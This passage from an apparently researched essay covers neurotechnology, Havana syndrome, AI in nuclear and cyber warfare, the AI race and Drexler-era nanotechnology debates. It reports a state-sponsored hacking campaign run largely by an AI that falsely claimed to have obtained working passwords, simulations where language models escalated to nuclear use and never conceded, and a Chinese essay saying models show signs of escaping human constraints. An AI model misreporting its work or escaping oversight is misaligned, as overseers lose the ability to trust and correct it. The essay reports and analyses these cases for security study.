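Iran denies having chemical weapons. This is hard to check from abroad, since every country needs anaesthetics for its hospitals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has inspectors, and any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member is known to have done so in nearly thirty years. Israel could not demand one because it has signed the chemical convention but not ratified it. FDD suggests that Israel consider joining, partly to press its complaints about Iran more effectively. The accusation is unlikely to start a war by itself, but it adds to the reasons some governments already have to attack Iran.

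### Devices that read or stimulate the brain

A brain–computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a machine. In January 2024 Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, put its first implant into a paralysed man, who used it to move a cursor and play chess. Two years later it had 21 people in its trials. Several other companies in America and China are testing implants, mostly to help people who cannot move or speak.

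Military money helped to create this field. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for work on artificial arms that amputees could control with their nerves. In 2015 it disclosed that a paralysed woman with a brain implant from that programme had flown a fighter jet in a simulator. A healthy pilot would gain little from brain surgery, since hands already work very well. DARPA has also tried to use brain signals to help intelligence analysts pick out important images. Such uses might make an army somewhat more efficient, though a rival could probably buy similar equipment.

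Stimulating the brain from outside the skull has improved learning in some laboratory tasks. It can also cause brief memory loss and disorientation, but the established methods require an operator to attach electrodes to the person's head or hold a magnetic coil close to it, so they would be impractical to use on an enemy soldier. A hacker might also tamper with a brain implant. This would be a frightening crime against a patient, but it would matter to international security only if officers or political leaders began to have such implants.

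Governments have nevertheless started to act on their suspicions. In December 2021 the United States restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, accusing them of supporting the Chinese military with biotechnology that included "purported brain-control weaponry". American officials did not explain what the weapons were or whether they worked.

International rules on neurotechnology deal mainly with patients and consumers, and no treaty specifically covers military brain devices. In November 2025 the members of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. The standard is voluntary and mostly covers consent, children and the privacy of brain data. The United States, where many of the leading companies are based, had announced a few months earlier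 that it would leave UNESCO.

### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Cuba began to report severe headaches, dizziness and other symptoms like those of concussion, in some cases after hearing a strange noise. More than 1,400 people connected with the US government have since reported such incidents around the world, according to *What the House report says about Havana Syndrome* (Silverman, 2026). Many of them believe that Russia attacked them with a device that directs energy at the brain.

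The suspicion damaged relations with Cuba before anyone had established a cause. In the autumn of 2017 the United States withdrew more than half of its embassy staff from Havana and expelled 15 Cuban diplomats, and for years most Cubans who wanted to emigrate to America had to apply in a third country. Cuba denied any involvement. President Trump had already begun to reverse his predecessor's opening to Cuba, so relations would probably have worsened without the incidents, but more slowly.

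American intelligence agencies have not settled what caused Havana syndrome in ten years. In 2022 an expert panel said that pulses of electromagnetic energy could "plausibly" explain some cases. In 2023 the agencies judged it unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible, and in January 2025 most of them called it very unlikely. Two disagreed in part, judging with low confidence that a foreign country might have a weapon that could cause such symptoms, or might even have used one in a few cases. A 2024 National Institutes of Health study found no significant sign of brain injury on scans, though the researchers stressed that the symptoms were real.

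In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments. Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* that Gabbard's office said the assessments had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed other views and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. Lillis adds that the previous administration had secretly spent more than $10 million on a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts. By July a government task force was investigating the incidents, according to Biddle's *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (2026). On 8 December the House Intelligence Committee accused CIA officials and some of the medical researchers of playing down brain injuries and covering up their own conduct. The committee did not say what had caused the symptoms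 or whether a foreign government was to blame.

The United States has therefore withdrawn its old answer without giving a new one. If the task force did find a weapon, the weapon might depend more on radio engineering than on neuroscience. The best-known American device of this type, the Active Denial System, heats people's skin until they run away. The US military sent one to Afghanistan in June 2010 and took it out of service a month later without using it.

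### Cognitive warfare

Military writers use "cognitive warfare" to mean attempts to gain an advantage by changing how an enemy's soldiers or citizens think. According to Rickli and Vllasi, a working group of Western and partner defence academies has studied both cognitive warfare and neurotechnology. Much of what the term "cognitive warfare" covers is propaganda, which has long been part of war.

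Neuroscience could help propagandists a little. In 2012, American researchers scanned the brains of about thirty smokers as they watched advertisements from three anti-smoking campaigns. Activity in one part of the brain predicted which campaign would bring the most calls to a helpline, while the smokers' own opinions did not. A propagandist could use the same method to choose between messages, though people could still resist the best one.

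Ordinary online propaganda often has little effect. Researchers who followed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users through the 2016 election found no meaningful link between seeing posts from Russian government accounts and changes in political attitudes or voting. AI has since made such material much cheaper to produce, but this is not an advance in neuroscience. Foreign propaganda can still cause serious disputes, because a government may resent the attempt even if it changes no votes.

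### The ban on chemical weapons

The case that neuroscience could cause global destabilisation is the weakest of the five. Neuroscientific weapons would have to reach their victims person by person or room by room, and they could not destroy an enemy's missiles. A possible exception is a weapon that could secretly disable the officers who control a country's nuclear forces. This would give an attacker a reason to strike first, but nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible.

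The danger to the Chemical Weapons Convention is more realistic. Schelling observed in the 1960s that enemies can keep a rule of "no gas" without negotiating, but to keep a rule of "some gas" they would have to agree on how much, where and against whom. Once soldiers have a chemical that supposedly spares lives, they may also use it to make killing easier. American troops in Vietnam used tear gas this way, and Russian special forces in Moscow shot people who were already unconscious.

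Events since 2002 give the argument only partial support. Reports that Russian forces used a similar chemical in Nalchik in 2005 remain unconfirmed, and no government is known to have repeated the Moscow operation on the same scale. In 2012 the Royal Society saw signs that both Russia and the United States might be developing such weapons, but in 2021 the United States helped lead the effort to outlaw their use. The worst violations of the convention involved much older chemicals. Syria's government used sarin and chlorine against its own people, and Russian agents used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The UK government also accuses Russia of using toxic chemicals along the front line in Ukraine, where OPCW laboratories have confirmed the presence of tear gas. The convention forbids tear gas in war, so soldiers there are already misusing a common police weapon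 in the way Crowley and Dando fear newer drugs could be misused.

If the ban collapsed, soldiers and civilians in the countries at war would suffer terribly, but the result would probably fall well short of a global catastrophe. Iraq used chemical weapons freely against Iranian troops and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s and killed many thousands of people with them, but bullets, shells and bombs killed hundreds of thousands in the same war.

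## Is artificial intelligence already making states less secure?

AI is the only one of the five technologies that armed forces already use widely in combat. During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the US military used it to analyse intelligence and suggest targets, which made targeting much faster, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). Most military AI speeds up work that governments already did, such as spying, planning, hacking and spreading propaganda. After an 18-month project with officials, companies and academics, the Federation of American Scientists similarly concluded in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI changes the speed and scale of existing risks and how they interact.

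This makes the effects of AI hard to separate from other causes of tension between states. The best evidence so far is about hacking and conventional war, while the most alarming claims, which are about nuclear weapons, rest mostly on inference.

### A few minutes to decide

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half as long. Once officers have checked the warning, a president might have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles land. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

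The system that gave Petrov a false alarm did not use AI, but people may be less inclined to doubt a more impressive machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, partly because their crews relied too heavily on the system's automatic identification. In a later experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much. Those who knew almost nothing were slightly suspicious of it, and experts were better at judging when to rely on it.

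There is little public evidence that AI has changed nuclear decisions yet. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, thought AI might become part of the systems that advise on using them, but that a human would always make the final decision. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work. The exceptions include protecting nuclear communications from hackers.

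AI could influence a nuclear decision without being connected to the missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* notes that AI already helps analysts interpret intelligence and choose targets in conventional wars, and that leaders would rely on the same analysts in a nuclear crisis. Every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) notes that governments have not agreed on what human control means or how to enforce it. A president with six minutes to choose from options drawn up by software would technically still be in control, even though the software had shaped the decision.

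### Fewer false alarms

AI could also make an accidental nuclear war less likely. Agahi describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the US Space Force recognise false missile tracks from an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier ones, or detect a failing sensor. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a system that detected a real launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. However, nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train these systems on simulations.

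A better warning system would help only if people understood how much to trust it. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and a system detects every attack but gives one false alarm every ten years. Each alarm then has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If AI reduced false alarms to one a century, that chance would rise to about 9 per cent, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Officers who had never known the system to fail might find this hard to believe. If they became more than ten times as likely to act on a false alarm, the better system would make an accidental war more likely.

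Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first and then, after some failures, to trust it less than it deserves. He also says it is too early to judge from evidence whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

Since outsiders cannot see what military systems would advise in a nuclear crisis, researchers have tested commercial language models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

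At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The most peaceful action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

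GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action short of total war, but a rule meant to represent accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, turned it into all-out war.

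Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". The models were playing to win, and in some scenarios they were told that their opportunity might not come again. A model that does not concede in such a game might still advise a real president to compromise.

### 380,000 answers

A larger but simpler test followed in August 2026 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. Half were about crises, and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked every version of each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

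In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. Nuclear-armed governments have behaved in roughly the same way since 1945, making many threats but no nuclear attacks.

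The models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For about a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and not in others. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

The answers also depended on the country. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies, which some answers mentioned, rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect, raising the rate by eight percentage points for one model and by less, or not at all, for the others.

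| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Games between two models | Separate multiple-choice questions |
| Models | 3 | 8 |
| Size | 21 games, 329 turns | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers |
| Use of nuclear weapons | In 95% of games | In under 2% of answers about crises |
| People given the same task | None | None |

The two results on nuclear use are less contradictory than they look. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 separate decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. Repetition could explain about half of Payne's figure. The rest probably comes from the deadlines, the pressure to win and opponents who were also escalating.

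These tests show that a model's advice can depend on chance, the wording of the question and which company made the model. That would matter to an officer who asked once, unaware that asking again might produce the opposite answer. The tests do not show what leaders would do with the advice, or whether human advisers would be more consistent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models in both studies with stronger ones, which may behave differently.

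Simulations can still be useful for planning. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that they could help analysts explore many ways a crisis might develop, but that nobody should use them to predict what will happen.

### Finding hidden missiles

Horowitz argues that a government's willingness to take risks with AI depends mostly on whether it believes its nuclear weapons could survive an attack. A government that doubts this may want its forces to respond automatically, while a more confident one can keep people in charge and wait for better information. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders, although accounts differ on how much of the process was automatic.

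AI could make governments nervous by helping their enemies find weapons that are now hard to locate. Russia and China have nuclear missiles on lorries that can leave their bases and hide. Drones and satellites could photograph huge areas, and AI could search the pictures far faster than people can. But finding a lorry is not enough to destroy it. If the lorry drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes half an hour to arrive, the lorry could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep tracking the lorry and redirect the missile in flight.

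The attacker would also have to destroy almost every launcher, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. If a country had 100 launchers, and an attack had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 0.6 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 per cent.

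Submarines are harder to find than lorries. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that might expose them and found that AI would help only by analysing sounds from underwater microphones. Sanchez expects this to bring gradual improvements and considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely for decades. Stefanick (2025) thinks new underwater technology is more likely to protect such submarines than to endanger them, partly because the oceans are so large. China is trying to build a network of underwater sensors, but Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that the country could not yet challenge American power under the sea.

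A sufficiently large lead in AI might overcome these obstacles. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a hypothetical surprise attack that destroys most of an enemy's weapons, after which missile defences stop the rest. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers at their bases in peacetime, so an attacker might not need to search for them. The United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. But Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that AI could make manufacturing so cheap that a superpower could afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

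No country is close to this. In the Congressional Budget Office's version of Golden Dome, the space-based interceptors would stop only about ten missiles. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment disagree with Pimpale. They argue in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that AI cannot give any country complete dominance as long as its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

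A government that lost confidence in its submarines could not replace them quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that America's first Columbia-class missile submarine will take about eleven years to build, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take ten. Russia or China might therefore respond to a distant or imaginary breakthrough by building more warheads now or preparing to launch them sooner.

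### Hackers with AI

The evidence on cyberattack is much more direct. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a hacking group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the AI made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that in September 2026 Anthropic published further evidence of governments and other groups trying to use advanced AI for hacking, propaganda and military purposes.

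AI helps defenders too. In a DARPA competition that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers planted in widely used software, and repaired 68 per cent. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and many hospitals and power stations run old software that is difficult to update. AI may therefore favour attackers at first and defenders later. How soon the advantage shifts will depend partly on how quickly organisations install repairs.

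Cyberattacks have so far caused less escalation between states than many people feared. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya, which spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. Western governments responded with sanctions and criminal charges. AI will allow more groups to carry out serious attacks, but even a large number of attacks may not lead to war if governments tolerate each one.

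An attack on military computers would be more dangerous. Some communications systems and satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A government that found an intruder in one of them could not easily tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing to disable its nuclear weapons. Nobody has reported a crisis that began this way, but such an intrusion would put a government under the same pressure as vulnerable missiles did in the Cold War.

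### Weapons that aim themselves

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further instructions from a person. In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can steer themselves for the last part of their flight, because jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. Usually a person has already chosen the target. It is less clear how often armies have let machines choose people to kill. A United Nations panel suggested in 2021 that autonomous drones had hunted retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020, but it did not establish that the drones had operated autonomously or killed anyone.

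Cheap drones can now threaten nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine hid more than a hundred of them in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked air bases used by bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that AI took over the guidance of some drones when they lost contact with their pilots. Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, attacks that disrupt its nuclear forces are possible grounds for nuclear retaliation, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. The Arms Control Association says that India also attacked sites connected with nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, which did not respond with nuclear weapons either.

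These cases suggest that leaders can distinguish between losing some of their nuclear forces and losing the ability to retaliate, but two cases are too few to show that such attacks are safe.

Machines that only suggest targets can also cause harm. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI without checking the intelligence behind it. The US military used AI in the campaign, but that does not prove AI was responsible for this strike. Still, when software produces targets faster than people can check them, errors in old intelligence are more likely to go unnoticed.

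Uncrewed weapons may sometimes make a crisis easier to control. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then cancelled it. He said killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a government that can fight without risking its own soldiers may be more willing to start a conflict.

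### Forged evidence

A false story can provoke a nuclear threat without AI. In December 2016 a fake news article claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there.

AI makes better forgeries possible, and people have already used them during a conflict between nuclear powers. In May 2025, while India and Pakistan were attacking each other, a fake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Several Indian news organisations repeated it. There is no sign that the video changed either government's decisions, but a forged order to attack would be more dangerous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that Russia and China have used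 such fakes in their propaganda, and that President Trump has shared AI-generated videos with false content.

Leaders can check a suspected fake against better sources than social media, and they can telephone rival governments. But a fake that convinces the public, which has neither advantage, could make it politically harder for leaders to back down, even if they knew it was false. Governments might also dismiss genuine evidence of an attack or a massacre as fake.

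### The race for a decisive lead

Some of the people most worried about AI and war are thinking about much more powerful systems than today's. AI can already help researchers build better AI, which might then help them improve it further. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how this could turn a small lead into a large one and make it practically impossible for other countries to catch up while the growth continued. The leader might also gain an advantage in other technologies, including weapons. A government that expected this would have a reason to race, even if it thought racing was dangerous. It might also have a reason to attack the leader before it became too strong.

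AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), evaluators at METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Different analyses of the tests put progress at between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The evaluators saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

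The public cannot examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

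Faster research does not necessarily produce a decisive lead. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another when AI doubles the pace of its research, and the second country's pace also doubles when it reaches the same stage. In those six months, the leader does work that would have taken a year at the old pace. The gap between their systems doubles, but the second country is still only six months behind. With METR's lowest and highest figures instead of a doubling, the gap would grow to 6.6 or 17.4 months of work at the old pace. If research kept accelerating, the gap would keep growing, but the delay would still be six months. Such a lead would be decisive only if six months were long enough to do something irreversible, such as disarming the other country. The delay could grow if the second country lacked computer chips, or shrink if it stole the leader's work.

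The early nuclear age is somewhat reassuring. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, but decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Leaders may be more frightened of AI, because some experts tell them that the first country to develop it fully could dominate the world permanently.

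### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way to keep the AI race under control. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate everyone else. It could start by spying and secretly interfering with the training of AI models, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally bomb them. If every government expected this, none would try to get far ahead. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

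Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this roughly describes the current situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. To make the situation more stable, they want governments to state clearly what would provoke sabotage, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. They also oppose a secret government crash programme to build superintelligence, which they expect would alarm China and invite an attack.

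Nuclear retaliation would come only after an attack, but under MAIM a government must act before its rival has harmed anyone, based on what the rival's AI might become. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made this objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They also doubted that sabotage would reliably stop a determined country, which could spread its computers over many sites. The threat of sabotage might encourage governments to hide their projects and finish them sooner.

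Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. METR's work at Anthropic supports this criticism. Even with the company's cooperation, the evaluators could not say whether its pace of progress had barely increased or nearly tripled. They were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. A foreign intelligence agency that counted chips and watched data centres from space might therefore miss it.

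A threat may make a government cautious without being perfectly reliable, as supporters could argue, but the rival would also have to feel safe holding back. China would need to believe that American sabotage would stop if China accepted limits, and the United States would need to believe the same of China. Neither could easily check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes building the checks into AI chips, so that a country could prove it was not using them to undermine another's nuclear deterrent. Governments have not yet adopted anything like this.

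*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries should cooperate rather than race, partly because a race would increase the risk of nuclear war. Cooperation would be easier if governments feared the technology as well as each other. According to the Arms Control Association, leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they might be close to automating AI research, and that humans might be unable to control the resulting systems.

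Similar warnings have appeared in China. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay saying that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described its language as the strongest on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

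The essay does not commit China to a policy, and suspicious American officials could read it as an attempt to persuade the United States to slow down while China caught up. Chinese officials could be equally suspicious of American warnings. But if the essay reflects what China's leaders believe, they have a selfish reason to accept limits, because a system that nobody could control would endanger the country that built it.

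## What became of earlier warnings, above all about nanotechnology?

Twenty years ago, nanotechnology held roughly the place in this debate that AI holds now. Some of its keenest promoters warned that it could start an unstoppable arms race. They also expected it to transform the economy within a decade or two, and several of their deadlines have now passed.

### A factory that could copy itself

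The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", machines small enough to hold molecules in place so that they would bond exactly where a designer wanted. In a more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), he described something closer to an ordinary factory, inside a box that would fit on a desk. Conveyors a few millionths of a millimetre across would carry simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon and nitrogen. Tiny devices would press the molecules together, and larger devices would join the resulting parts into a finished product. He later called this molecular manufacturing, because governments and companies were by then using "nanotechnology" for almost any work with very small particles or structures.

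Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by an American charitable funder, lists the performance Drexler expected. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, and the factory would build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. The devices would be fast because they would be small. An arm a million times shorter than an ordinary factory robot's has a millionth as far to move, so it can repeat the movement about a million times as often.

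A nanofactory could also build another nanofactory. If that took 10,000 seconds, one factory would become about a million after 20 doublings, or 56 hours, unless raw materials or electricity ran out first.

In 1986 Drexler warned that small self-copying machines, if free to roam, might outcompete plants and microbes and consume the living world. People called this "grey goo", and Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) made it famous. Drexler later backed away from the warning. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) described a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American group. They argued that machines that do not copy themselves would manufacture things more simply and efficiently, so nobody would need to build the roaming kind. Drexler complained that the scare had distracted people from serious issues such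 as strategic competition.

The two men withdrew the warning about accidental grey goo, but according to Open Philanthropy, both still thought someone could build it on purpose, and Phoenix expected that someone would eventually try. They considered other dangers more likely and more urgent.

### Weapons by the boxful

The main security argument was about weapons production and did not depend on grey goo. A country with nanofactories could make drones, missiles or centrifuges for enriching uranium in days, from materials too common for anyone to restrict. Inspectors would have little to look for, since the factories could be small and might have been making civilian goods the day before. Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, put a fast arms race leading to global war among the main dangers. Many countries could afford to enter such a race, and since none could count its rivals'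 weapons, each might arm on suspicion or attack first. Countries that made everything at home would also trade less, and so lose one reason to keep the peace.

Drexler concluded that the United States must not fall behind, writing in 2003 that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament". He was warning of an arms race, but this argument also gave his own country a reason to start one. An early scenario in *Policy and Prospects*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, had Japan in the lead, Europe second and the United States trailing, while strategists on all sides grew more alarmed the longer they studied the subject.

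As a safeguard, Drexler suggested designing nanofactories that could make only a limited range of products, and no weapons. This might stop a criminal who bought one, but it would not stop a government that could build its own.

### Fingers, enzymes and love

The warning mattered only if the machines were possible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and campaigned for public spending on nanotechnology, thought they were impossible. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

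*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed the fingers Smalley objected to, which would grip individual atoms. He argued that the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so a machine only has to bring two molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do in living cells.

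Smalley then raised a better objection. He wrote that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon crystals or steel. Chemists already knew that some enzymes work in other liquids, but his general point about materials stands. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that machines rather than a liquid would bring the molecules together. He said that if a reaction went wrong, engineers could change the molecules, their position or their surroundings, or aim for a different product.

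In the final reply, Smalley wrote that a robot arm in a vacuum could certainly push two molecules together and get a reaction, but usually not the desired one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He had seen no convincing argument that the list of conditions and products that would work reliably was anything but "very, very short".

Both men had a stake in the dispute. Smalley feared that the whole field would lose public support because of frightening stories, and Drexler wanted the government to back his programme. Two official reviews failed to settle the question. In 2004 the Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. Two years later the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it said nobody could reliably predict how fast or how accurate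 such a factory would be, and it recommended experiments.

### Eighteen atoms

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now carried out some of those experiments with money from the Canadian government and a company that prints banknotes. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, stood molecules upright on a piece of silicon, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. They covered a second piece of silicon with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and then removed the hydrogen at chosen spots. When they moved a bare spot up against a molecule, the carbon pair bonded to the spot and stayed there when they pulled the two pieces apart.

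This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The researchers used it to draw an X out of nine pairs, 18 atoms in all. They also added second pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms, with success rates between 84 and 92 per cent.

A companion study helps to decide between Drexler and Smalley. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same molecule on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it tore a silicon atom out of the surface, the kind of unwanted reaction Smalley had predicted. The team then changed the conditions, which was Drexler's remedy. They redesigned the molecule so that it would only remove silicon, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and it did so in all 163 attempts.

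Smalley was therefore wrong that dry, mechanical chemistry could not be precise. He may still be right that few reactions are useful, since the company has so far shown only a handful, involving carbon, silicon and hydrogen. This work is still very far from a working factory.

| | Drexler's nanofactory | The Ottawa experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over a million operations a second per device | One transfer at a time, with repeated checks |
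| Product | One kilogram in under three hours | A pattern of 18 carbon atoms |
| Temperature | Around room temperature | About −269 °C for the carbon patterns |
| Able to copy itself | Yes | No |

A kilogram of carbon contains about 50 trillion trillion atoms, so speed is a problem for any factory that builds atom by atom. Reliability is as large a problem. With a 93 per cent success rate at each step, the chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is less than one in a thousand, so a factory would need far better chemistry or a quick way to correct mistakes. Blue and colleagues have made a start on correcting mistakes by picking up stray silicon atoms. *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic account from Biostasis, accepts that the experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler.

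Other laboratories can move more atoms, but they do so to change an existing material rather than to build an object from parts. MIT (2026) described a method for moving tens of thousands of atoms within a material in minutes, at room temperature.

### What AI has changed

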